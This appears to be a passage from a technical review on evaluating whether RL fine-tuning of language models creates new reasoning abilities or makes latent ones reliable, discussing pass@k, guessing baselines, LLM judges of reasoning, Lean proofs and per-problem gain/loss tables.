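Real verifiers also tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges, so collecting more judgments often doesn't help. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that if the penalty for submitting a wrong answer is ten times the reward for a right one, the best number of samples is zero for almost all the models it examined.

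The check used in place of an oracle can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same candidate. If a test wrongly passes 1% of bad programs, a model that can't solve the problem has a 1% chance of passing on a single try but a 15% chance of passing at least once in 16 attempts. This error favours the base model, so the matching N comes out too small.

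However, there is evidence that base models already hold much of the information needed for selection. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used a base model's own probabilities to choose among its responses, without training or an answer key. Their method aims to sample each complete response in proportion to its base probability raised to a power greater than 1, which makes likely responses even more likely. It repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps either the new version or the old one depending on how probable each is.

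This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice without regard to how well the text can continue. On MATH-500, single answers from the sampler were nearly as good as those from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and on the HumanEval programming tasks they were better. The method uses far more computation per answer, but any selection it makes relies on the base model's own probabilities.

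Training may also need little information from the reference answers. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared rewarding a model for matching the reference answer with rewarding it for matching its own most frequent answer, even where that answer was wrong. For five models, the two rewards pushed the weights in the same direction on average, within measurement error. Wilson and colleagues explain that in a normal training batch, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the errors from wrong majorities point in unrelated directions and cancel out. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the update from majority votes still raised the expected rate of correct answers on 82% of those problems.

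So the model's own consensus could supply most of the knowledge of what to select, at least where its errors are unsystematic. But the equivalence holds for individual updates, and training with the true answers still ended ahead. The result also shows that most of the improvement on a given problem comes from training on other problems. This complicates the view that training filters each problem's solutions separately, because it looks more like learning general habits than promoting particular solutions.

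### From reliable behaviour to unsupported behaviour

Li and Liu call training elicitation when it makes accessible behaviour more reliable, and creation when it changes which behaviour is accessible. They distinguish four regimes between these two.

Training can make a behaviour more reliable when the base model already produces it under ordinary sampling. Following a requested format is a typical example. In such cases, the matching N will be very small, and supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may give similar results.

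*Rare but reachable behaviour.* The base model seldom succeeds on one try but succeeds within a larger sampling budget. Li and Liu warn that people easily mistake improvements here for the creation of a new ability, because the gains can be large and sudden. Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Under the idealised solution described above, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.25 gives a success rate of 36%, and reducing the weight to 0.15 gives 89%, so a modest change in one training setting can look like a new ability. With the weight of 0.001 that Zhao and colleagues used, the ideal solution would almost always be right even if the base model succeeded once in a million attempts. In practice, then, the main obstacle to promoting a rare solution through reinforcement learning is usually the difficulty of sampling one, rather than the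 penalty.

Some behaviours require a series of steps that the model rarely gets right in a row. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, a complete attempt succeeds once in ten billion. A system that can check each step and keep the good ones needs only about 100 attempts at single steps. Search, rewards for partial progress and tools can all help in this way, and Li and Liu count the resulting gains as creation.

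A behaviour is unsupported if the base model gives it no probability at all. There is then nothing to reinforce, so progress requires new information or a different learning process.

If premises 2 and 3 hold, a match at small N places most of the gain in the first two regimes. It can't distinguish very rare behaviour from unsupported behaviour, because both appear as an unbroken run of failures. Strictly, no behaviour is unsupported in a model that samples from its full distribution, since every output has some probability, so the line between these two regimes depends on the sampling budget.

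Li and Liu's classification also settles part of the disagreement by definition. To the objection that reinforcement learning does create abilities, they reply that the search or interaction that comes with it is responsible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR alone can create them, by making the model more reliable at small sub-tasks it can already solve until it can chain them into reasoning that was previously absent. On the ten-step proof, raising the success rate of each step from 10% to 90% would raise that of the whole proof from one in ten billion to 35%. The base model could already complete each step some of the time, but few people would say that it could already write the proof.

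### Whether any cutoff is principled

Calling an ability latent requires choosing the largest N at which a success still counts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) sets no limit on N. It defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems the model would ever solve under unlimited resampling, and counts training as expanding the boundary only if the trained model can solve a problem outside that set. Under this definition, nearly every problem is already inside the boundary, so almost no training could count as an expansion.

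A more natural cutoff is the number of attempts that reinforcement learning samples and compares for each problem, which is usually small. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) describes a set-up with eight attempts, in which a problem has no influence on the update if all eight fail. After training, success rates rose substantially on MATH-500 problems that the base model had solved moderately often, but hardly rose on those where its success rate had been near zero. On this view, a matching N of up to 8 has a causal meaning, because a group of eight attempts at such a problem would typically have included a success to reward.

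The threshold is only approximate, however. A problem with a success rate of 0.005 produces at least one success in about 4% of groups of eight, so training would find one after 25 visits on average. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that the success rate on a problem can also rise through updates from other problems, even if no attempt at it succeeds. And supervised fine-tuning has no groups of attempts, so the threshold doesn't apply to distillation. Qu recommends setting the threshold relative to the training budget, fixing it before training and testing how much the conclusions change with other values, but admits having no principled way to choose it.

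Yue and colleagues appeal to practicality, describing 128 and 1,024 samples as realistic. This is a reasonable way to judge what a determined user could extract, but the answer changes as sampling gets cheaper, and a model's abilities presumably don't depend on the price of sampling. The KL bound doesn't provide a cutoff either, because after the first few samples each doubling of N adds roughly the same amount to the bound, approaching 0.69 nats.

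It is best to report the matching N itself, because what counts as small depends on the purpose. A forecast of reinforcement learning would compare N with the number of attempts in training, and an assessment of misuse would compare it with the number of attempts an attacker could make and check.

### What a failure to match would show

A match puts an upper limit on how much training needed to change the model, though the actual change may have been larger. A failure to match gives a minimum for the actual change. If the base model fails a problem 128 times out of 128, its success rate is below 2.3% with 95% confidence. A fine-tuned model that always solves the problem has therefore moved at least 3.8 nats from the base model on that problem, regardless of how it was trained.

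That still leaves open whether training created the ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a stricter criterion, that the trained model solves problems the base model never solves when both get the same large number of attempts. It also notes that ordinary RLVR has trouble producing this result because it lacks successes to reward. If the base model fails to match a distilled model, the gap is easier to explain, since the teacher's examples can supply what the base model never sampled. If it fails to match a model trained with plain RLVR, an evaluator should first suspect the set-up (a token limit or answer format that penalises the base model), and then that the base model's successes are too rare for the evaluation to catch.

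Qu found such a case. The task was to apply two to four simple operations to a five-digit string, and Qu had taught a small Gemma model each operation but never a mixture of them. The model failed all 64 attempts at each of 150 held-out problems. Reinforcement learning still raised its single-try score to 48%, which best-of-N sampling from the original model would not match at any N up to 64. Two Qwen models that had also failed every attempt stayed at zero after reinforcement learning.

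The explanation for the difference was in the training logs. Before training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the held-out problems would include no successes about 64% of the time.

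## Checking whether correct answers came from correct reasoning

An oracle verifier for mathematics usually checks only the final answer, so it accepts a bad argument that happens to reach the right one. The base model has N chances to produce such a lucky answer, while the fine-tuned model has only one. If lucky answers make up much of the base model's score, the matching N will be too small, and premise 2 (that the passing answers reflect reasoning) fails.

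### What guessing alone would score

A guesser who picks at random among m possible answers is right on 1/m of attempts. Putting that success rate into the pass@k formula gives:

| Answer format | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 90% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten options | 10% | 57% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 12% | 64% |

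AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing adds less than a percentage point to a best-of-8 score. On a four-option test, guessing alone could explain almost any case where best-of-8 sampling matches the fine-tuned model's score.

An evaluator can compute the guesser's curve using each problem's own m, average it over problems, and plot it on the same axes as the model's curve. A second plot can show how much of the gap between the guesser's score and 100% the model closes, which is (model − guesser) / (1 − guesser). On a four-option test with eight samples, the guesser scores 90%, so a model that scores 95% closes only half of the gap.

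For open-ended questions, uniform guessing is too weak a baseline because some answers are much more common than others. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) built a stronger baseline for MATH by ranking the training set's answers by frequency and submitting the same k most common answers for every test problem. With 1,000 guesses, this scored 73%, while Pythia-160M reached 57% with 10,000 samples. Every Pythia model scored below the guessing baseline. Yona and colleagues also read ten responses in which Pythia-12B, the best of these models, had reached the right answer, and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine.

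Llama-3-70B scored 97% with 1,000 samples, well above the baseline. But ten samples followed by 990 of the stock guesses scored 91%. Yona and colleagues conclude that nearly all the benefit of sampling comes from the first few attempts. That conclusion is a little strong, since 1,000 samples from the model left 3% of the problems unsolved, while the combination left 9%. Their list of guesses also has an advantage over a model because it contains no repeats. A fairer baseline would draw answers at random in proportion to their frequency, allowing repeats.

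A model's guesses also draw on the problem. If partial reasoning rules out all but 50 of AIME's 1,000 possible answers, random picks among those 50 pass best-of-16 about 28% of the time, compared with 1.6% for blind guessing. A baseline that ignores the question misses this effect. It is debatable whether such a correct answer is only luck, since ruling out the other answers takes some mathematics.

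Models tend to repeat their mistakes, so they get fewer answers right by chance than uniform guessing would. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers matched in 14% of pairs on AIME and 65% on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option science test. Uniform guessing would give 0.1% and 33%. Turning reasoning mode on, with the same weights, raised the model's figures to 26% and 77%.

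Guessing makes large-k scores on multiple-choice tests hard to interpret, even for comparing models. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass@32 of 77.84% on GPQA-Diamond for Qwen3-4B-Base, far below the 99.99% expected from uniform guessing among the four options. The paper's training method, which aims to make responses more varied, raised the score to 84.85%. Some of that gain could have come from spreading guesses over more of the options.

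### Reading the rare successes by hand

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading the base model's reasoning themselves. They picked the problems that a model solved at least once but on fewer than 5% of attempts, where luck should matter most, and read every response with a correct answer. They counted a problem as properly solved if at least one of those responses contained a valid chain of thought. The intervals below are exact binomial intervals.

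| Benchmark | Model | Problems with a valid chain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 24 of 25 | 80% to 100% |
| GSM8K | Trained with RLVR | 23 of 25 | 74% to 99% |
| AIME 2024 | Base | 5 of 6 | 36% to 100% |
| AIME 2024 | Trained with RLVR | 4 of 6 | 22% to 96% |

(They left out a seventh AIME problem for the base model because its solution skipped steps and they could not tell whether it was valid.)

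The GSM8K result is fairly solid, but those are grade-school problems. Most of the dispute is about AIME. The six AIME problems are enough to show that the base model didn't guess its way through all the problems it rarely solved, but too few to rule out that it guessed its way through half of them.

The criterion also requires only one valid chain, which shows that the base model *can* reason its way to an answer within the budget, but the matching N depends on how often it does. If the model reached the right answer 20 times but reasoned soundly only once, its success rate for sound solutions is a twentieth of the measured rate, and it would need many more samples to match the fine-tuned model. When the matching N is near 8, it depends mainly on problems that the base model solves on 2% to 33% of attempts, and this check left out most of those problems.

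### Requiring sound reasoning as well

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that correct answers from incorrect reasoning are common enough to reverse the conclusion about RLVR. They replace pass@k with CoT-Pass@K, which is calculated the same way but counts a sample only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct.

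Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. There were too many responses for people to read, so they used another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge them. They prompted it to look for calculation errors, invalid logic, misused concepts and missing steps, even where the final answer was right. It judged each response three times, and they reported results under three rules, which required at least one approval, a majority, or all three.

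Some of the base model's rejected solutions contain obvious errors in reasoning. On an AIME 2024 problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, put its centre in the wrong place and still arrived at the correct answer, 480. On an AIME 2025 problem, it wrote a program that solved the wrong equation and then simply stated that the output was 259, which was also correct.

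For AIME, Wen and colleagues published counts for every problem, based on 1,024 samples from each model. A larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, assessed the reasoning by majority vote. The single-sample scores and matching N below follow from those counts. The rows that require sound reasoning apply that requirement to both models.

| Benchmark | What counts | Base, one sample | Trained, one sample | Base, 1,024 samples | Trained, 1,024 samples | Matching N |
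|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Answer | 8.7% | 50.9% | 26 of 30 | 27 of 30 | about 40 |
| AIME 2024 | Answer and reasoning | 5.6% | 29.8% | 15 of 30 | 23 of 30 | about 40 |
| AIME 2025 | Answer | 3.6% | 36.0% | 23 of 30 | 26 of 30 | about 40 |
| AIME 2025 | Answer and reasoning | 1.8% | 29.9% | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 | about 800 |

When only the answer counts, the two models solve nearly the same number of problems with 1,024 samples. Blind guessing would solve about 19 of 30 problems with that many samples, so those scores are weak evidence about reasoning. When the reasoning must also be sound, the trained model solves 8 more problems than the other model on AIME 2024 and 14 more on AIME 2025.

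The stricter standard barely changes the matching N on AIME 2024, because it lowers both the trained model's single-try score and the base model's curve. On AIME 2025 it raises the matching N about twentyfold, but that estimate depends on one problem, where the judge approved two of the base model's 1,024 responses. Without those two, the base model would not match the trained model at any N up to 1,024. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gap is wider on AIME 2025 because the contest took place after the base model's training ended, so the model could not have seen the solutions.

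The result doesn't extend to every benchmark. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model found sound solutions to most problems given enough attempts, and the trained model's advantage was much smaller. On Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues also tested Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It had no clear lead over its base model on either AIME benchmark at large K, even when they checked the reasoning. They suspect that distillation had already taught the base model most of what this kind of reinforcement learning could.

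They also offer a theory of why rewarding only answers could improve reasoning. GRPO, the algorithm behind many RLVR models, scores each attempt against the average of its group. Suppose a quarter of the attempts at a problem use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use flawed reasoning and reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.3, so sound attempts score 0.6 above it on average and flawed ones 0.2 below. Training then makes sound reasoning more likely, as long as it leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does.

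The theorem covers only the problems in training, and training stops favoring correct reasoning on a problem once every attempt gives the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model after 400 steps answered most training problems correctly almost every time. On a typical one of these problems, the judge still rejected the reasoning given for about 30% of the right answers.

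### How far to trust the judge

A judge that occasionally approves a flawed solution brings back the problem it was meant to remove, because its errors also accumulate as K grows. If each check wrongly approved 10% of flawed solutions and the three checks erred independently, a majority would approve 2.8% of flawed solutions, all three would approve 0.1%, and at least one would approve 27%. If a model then gave 81 right answers to a problem, all by flawed reasoning, the chance of approving at least one would be 90% under the majority rule and 8% if all three checks had to approve.

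Real checks are not independent, because the same model reads the same text three times and may miss the same error each time. So the strictest rule gives less protection than this calculation suggests.

These errors probably favour the trained model, because it has far more right answers with rejected reasoning (about 6,500 on AIME 2024, against about 970 for the base model), and each is another chance for a mistaken approval. The judge approved the reasoning behind one of the trained model's 483 right answers to one AIME 2024 problem, and one of its 108 right answers to an AIME 2025 problem. Wen and colleagues found that judges agreed with each other less about the trained model's reasoning, which has fewer and subtler errors, and they acknowledge that a judge may miss some of them. The manual checks they describe concentrate on solutions the judge had rejected, and checking those doesn't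 reveal mistaken approvals.

Even so, mistaken approvals are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If a problem counts only when the judge approved more than five of a model's 1,024 responses, the trained model still leads by 20 problems to 11 on AIME 2024 and by 16 to 8 on AIME 2025. The overall pattern was also the same with three different judges.

The judge may also reject terse but valid solutions. On the DAPO training problems, the base model's typical approved solution was 862 tokens long, compared with 2,266 for the trained model, so a judge told to look for missing steps will find more to object to in the base model's work. On one AIME 2025 problem, the base model gave the right answer in 160 of 1,024 attempts, and the judge approved none of those 160 solutions. Blind guessing would produce about one right answer, so the result is hard to attribute to luck. The model may have used an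 unjustified shortcut that happens to work, which is neither sound reasoning nor random guessing.

Reasoning judged incorrect also varies widely in quality. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on the trained model's responses, and the copies improved substantially even when the judge had found an error in every training response.

The two camps' findings on rarely solved problems differ less than their conclusions suggest. In the AIME 2024 counts, the base model solved 17 problems at least once but on fewer than 5% of attempts, and the judge approved at least one solution for 7 of them. Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning for 5 of 6 problems. They sampled separately and applied their own standard, so the comparison is rough, but with so few problems, a difference this size could easily be due to chance. Together, the results suggest that some of the base model's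 rare correct answers on AIME came from sound reasoning and many came from other means.

### Answer formats that resist guessing

A simpler approach is to choose tasks on which guessing rarely works. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k curves for this reason and plots open-ended mathematics and reasoning tasks up to k = 128. This takes little effort and should be the default for any comparison that uses more than a handful of samples. Guessing can still work on open-ended tasks, as the 73% from stock answers on MATH shows. Long or unusual answers do more to prevent successful guessing than an open format alone.

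Another option is to limit k. Le and colleagues stop at 32, arguing that larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the correct answer by accident. The right limit depends on the answer format. On AIME, the chance of at least one correct blind guess stays below 5% up to k = 51. On a four-option test, it is already 25% on the first attempt, so the cap doesn't keep lucky guesses out of their GPQA-Diamond scores. A cap this low also makes it impossible to study solutions that appear once in several hundred attempts.

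Programming tasks are much harder to guess, because a program has to produce the correct output on every unit test. Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both accept ordinary pass@k for code. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with trained ones on code as well as mathematics, but Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its distilled base model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems, at up to 1,024 samples. Lucky answers can hardly explain either result, so the disagreement over RLVR can't be only about guessing.

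Some programs that pass unit tests still fail on untested inputs, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* points out that more sampling cannot fix this. An evaluator who relies on a large k should therefore run additional tests on the passing programs.

Formal proof is the strictest check. In a language such as Lean, a program verifies every step of a proof, so a response with an invalid argument cannot pass. A model may still find a valid proof by trial and error.

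He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, used Lean to test whether reinforcement learning does more than sharpen what a model already produces. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which was already fine-tuned to write proofs, on about 9,600 theorems. On 200 held-out theorems, training clearly improved the score with 1 to 16 attempts, but the trained model scored lower than its base model with larger numbers of attempts, up to 512. So a crossover can appear even when every success is a valid proof. Each theorem is worth half a percentage point, so the exact size of the loss at 512 attempts is uncertain.

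He et al. attributed the loss to training that reinforced some correct proofs more than others. They ranked each theorem's correct proofs by their probability under the base model. Training usually raised the probability of the most probable proofs but almost never that of the least probable. The score at large N depends mainly on theorems whose correct proofs the base model rarely produces, so training did little to raise it.

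The score at large N improved substantially when the reward for a correct proof was reduced by up to a quarter, with the largest reduction for the most probable proof in its group. The score at one and two attempts fell slightly. The number of training theorems solved shows the same effect. Each model made 32 attempts at every theorem before training on it. The untrained model solved 7,707 of 9,600, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version with the changed reward solved 8,065, though that version also used a stronger KL penalty and took two optimisation passes over each batch. The narrowing therefore seems to come at least partly from a particular training recipe, not from reinforcement learning as such.

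*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also reports gains with repeated attempts. Training rewarded individual proof steps that Lean accepted, as well as complete proofs. With 32 attempts per theorem, a 7-billion-parameter prover improved from 55.9% to 57.1% on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and from 17.2% to 18.6% on ProofNet, which covers university mathematics. These gains are small and don't show whether the original prover would have caught up with more attempts.

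Formal proofs can also mislead, because the formal statement may not match the original problem. Most of the theorems that He and colleagues used came from a collection that software had translated from ordinary language into Lean. If a translation error makes a theorem trivial, a valid proof of it doesn't show that the original problem was solved. Skill at writing Lean may also differ from skill at solving the same problem in words, so a match or crossover in one doesn't establish the same result in the other.

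## Checking which problems each model solves

Matching totals do not show that fine-tuning improved the model on problems it could already solve, even if every correct answer comes from sound reasoning, because the totals may come from different problems. The table describes an invented benchmark of 100 problems and gives the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Models A and B are fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

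| Problems | Base model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 30 hard | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 20 hardest | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| pass@1 | 46.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The base model scores 62.0% with ten attempts per problem and 62.9% with eleven, so the matching N is 11 for both fine-tuned models. Model A gained 13.5 of its 16 points on the hard problems, where its success rate rose from one in twenty attempts to one in two, and the other 2.5 on the easy ones. People usually call this making an ability reliable. Model B gained all 16 points on problems that the base model never solves. The base model matched B's score only by solving more of the easy and hard problems, on which B had not improved.

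In this example, the fine-tuned models' own sampling curves would show the difference, since A's levels off at 80% and B's rises to 100%. But the curves don't always show a difference, because a model that gained the 20 hardest problems and lost 20 others would also level off at 80%. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small case of this on one part of LiveBench, a general test of language models. AceReason-Nemotron-7B and its base model each solved 12 questions, or 24%, but only 10 of the questions were the same.

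### A table of problems

The fix is to compare the models problem by problem. Wu and colleagues sort problems by whether both models solve them at least once, only the trained model does (gained), only the base model does (lost), or neither does.

This check requires giving both models the same number of attempts. Suppose an evaluator gave the base model 11 attempts and model A one, so that both solved the same total number of problems. Model A would seem to have gained about nine problems and lost about nine, although it can solve exactly the same 80 problems as the base model. With 128 attempts each, luck has almost no effect in this example. Model A and the base model solve the same 80 problems, while model B solves those 80 and the other 20.

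"Solved at least once" is still a crude label. If the base model solved the 20 hardest problems on 2% of attempts, it would solve 18 or 19 of them at least once in 128 tries. Model B's table would then look almost like A's, despite a jump from 2% to 80%. It is better to record both models' success rates on every problem and work out where the gain in pass@1 came from:

| Base success rate | Model A's gain (points) | Model B's gain (points) |
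|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 |

A match supports the latent-ability explanation much more strongly if most of the gain comes from problems the base model solves at a measurable rate.

### What a run of failures can show

The base model's column can contain zeros only because the example is invented. In practice, an evaluator sees a run of failures, which is compatible with many success rates. If the success rate is p, the chance of 128 straight failures is (1 − p)^128, which is 5% when p is 2.3% and smaller for any larger p. So after 128 straight failures, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 2.3%, but can't rule out a rate of 1%, which would produce such a run 28% of the time.

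The general limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n once n is more than a few dozen.

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 4,352 | 0.07% |

An upper limit on the base model's solve rate is often all the evaluator needs. If the base model failed all 128 attempts at a problem and the fine-tuned model solves it 80% of the time, the solve rate has probably risen at least 35-fold, and it hardly matters whether the base model's rate was 2% or zero. If the fine-tuned model solved the problem only once in 128 attempts, its results are barely distinguishable from the base model's.

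### Why selected problems need fresh samples

The 95% confidence level applies to a problem chosen before anyone sampled it. But evaluators usually sample the base model on a whole benchmark and then pick out the problems with no successes, which selects for problems where the model was unlucky. Of 1,000 problems with a true success rate of 3%, about 20 would show 128 straight failures, and the upper limit of 2.3% would be too low for all of them.

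Looking only at problems the base model failed can also show a gain where there is none. Suppose the base model and the trained model both have a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, and each model gets 128 attempts per problem. The base model will fail every attempt on about 28 problems, and the trained model will solve about 20 of those 28. Training will appear to have made about 20 new problems solvable and, by the same arithmetic, to have lost about 20 others.

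The solution is to draw new samples from the base model on the apparently gained problems and estimate its success rates from those alone. In this example, a second batch of 128 attempts would solve 14 or 15 of the 20 problems, and a batch of 1,000 would almost certainly solve them all. Apparently lost problems need to be retested the same way, with new samples from the trained model.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026; not the Yang who tested the crossovers) compared 20 public models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting points, using eight samples per problem. On 144 physics problems, only the trained model found a solution, even though the base model had finished all eight of its answers within the token limit. Yang then resampled the problems or read the solutions, and only about five of these gains (3.5%) held up. This is not very surprising, because a model that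 fails eight times could still have a success rate of up to 31%.

Shan Yang also estimated how much such problems contribute to pass@1. Yang took the trained model's score on problems the base model left unsolved and subtracted the base model's score on problems the trained model left unsolved. If training changed nothing, luck contributes equally to both scores and cancels out. The net contribution was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. But the subtraction also cancels real gains against real losses, so the net contribution can be small even if many problems switched between solved and unsolved.

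Claims of new abilities sometimes rest on very few problems. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) reports that its training method solved 8.8% of the solvable problems in AMC23 that neither the base model nor a model trained with the standard algorithm solved. The percentages in its overlap table imply 34 solvable problems, so 8.8% is three problems. Each model had 16 attempts per problem, and failing all 16 is consistent with the base model having a success rate of up to 17% on each of the three.

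Problems that a model stops solving during training can remain unsolved even with many more samples. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compared two checkpoints from the same reinforcement-learning run on 150 problems, with 320 samples per problem. The model solved 58 problems at both step 50 and step 275, 33 only at step 50, and none only at step 275. The later checkpoint solved none of those 33 problems in up to 2,048 further attempts at each. It also tried 33 comparable problems from the group of 58 and solved every one within 64 attempts, a difference that chance can hardly explain.

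### Problems gained and lost in training

Yue and colleagues describe the problems their trained model solves as nearly a subset of those the base model solves. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a different base model and its trained version solved the same 19 problems. The base model also solved four that the trained model did not, and the trained model solved one that the base model did not.

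The AIME result is weaker than it looks, because only seven problems were left for the trained model to newly solve. Even if training typically made a third of such problems solvable, the trained model would solve none of the seven about 6% of the time. The lists also don't show how often each model succeeded. Some entries on both lists may be lucky guesses, because the paper's AIME curves use 1,024 attempts per problem.

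Wu and colleagues made the same kind of table for several thousand questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. Each model had at least 1,024 attempts per question, except OLMo-2-1B and its base model, which had 256 and answered only mathematics questions.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
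| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

The trained model loses more problems than it gains in every row, but both numbers are small compared with the number of problems both models solve. The exception is OLMo-2-1B, where about a tenth of the problems the trained model solves are new. The lost column probably includes some problems that the base model solved by luck. On AIME, Wu and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 attempts, enough to solve nearly every problem by blind guessing, and a trained model that gives fewer different answers will make fewer lucky guesses.

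They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in two ways on the same dataset. Gains equalled or outnumbered losses on all six benchmarks after SFT, but losses outnumbered gains on four of the six after reinforcement learning with DAPO.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues tracked which problems a model could solve as training went on. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of competition problems and tested it on 976 others. Before training, the model solved 711 of the 976 at least once in 256 attempts and failed on 265. After two passes, it solved 70 of the 265 (26%). By the end of training, it solved 38 of the 265 (14%) but had lost 152 of the original 711 (21%), a net loss of 114 problems. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve, but that larger losses hide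 the gains.

They also calculated how likely a gain was to arise by chance. If training did not change a problem's success rate, each correct answer is equally likely to be in the batch from before training or the one from after, so the probability that all c correct answers are in the later batch is about 1 in 2^c. A single correct answer is weak evidence of a gain because it would be in the later batch about half the time, whereas all five of five correct answers would be there only about 3% of the time.

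| By the end of training | All | With 2 or more successes | With 5 or more successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained | 38 | 17 | 3 |
| Lost | 152 | 91 | 32 |

(For lost problems, the successes are the base model's.)

The evidence for losses is much stronger than the evidence for gains. If a problem's success rate stays the same, it has at most about a 0.9% chance of going from no successes to five or more, and the same limit applies to the reverse. Across 976 problems, luck should therefore produce no more than about nine such cases in each direction. There were 32 losses and only three gains of this size.

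Yuan and colleagues also defend the gains by noting that 68 of the 265 problems were solved at two or more checkpoints in a row. That doesn't rule out selection either. If the base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and later checkpoints would then usually solve the problem even if training had done nothing. Drawing a second batch of samples from the base model on all 265 problems would show how many of the gains were real.

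In July 2026, Zhou dealt with part of the selection problem by using one batch of base-model samples to sort 3,000 problems by difficulty and another to measure changes. The problems of most interest were the ones the base model solved on roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning lost an average of 654 of these across three training runs, while a modified version lost 91. The modified version trained as usual on problems the base model had solved at least once in eight attempts, and on the others it penalised the model for moving away from the base model.

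The size of these losses is doubtful, because the same paper reports 201 losses across all 3,000 problems for ordinary training and 73 for the modified version, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. The modification reduced losses on both counts, by a factor of about seven on the first and nearly three on the second. That at least suggests that ordinary training destroys some rare successes that a more cautious method can keep.

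### The same starting point with opposite results

Yang found two AIME 2024 problems that the base model of ProRL-1.5B solved 14 times each in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the trained model solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. Splitting the 128 new attempts into halves gave 53 and 52 successes on the first problem and none on the second, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference. A best-of-N comparison does not distinguish the two problems, because the base model can solve both within a modest number of attempts. It therefore misses that training made the model reliable on one problem and apparently removed its ability to solve the other.

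This pair is part of a wider pattern. If training had the same effect on all problems with the same base success rate, sampling noise would put about 5% of the problems outside Yang's 95% range. For ProRL, 38% fell outside it.

The next table covers the four models Yang tested on 1,060 competition problems with a 32k-token limit. Yang reports the number of problems lost, and the number gained follows from the difference between the models' scores at 128 attempts.

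| Trained model | Lost | Gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 33 | 12 | −21 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 33 | 11 | −22 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 14 | 22 | +8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 22 | 21 | −1 |

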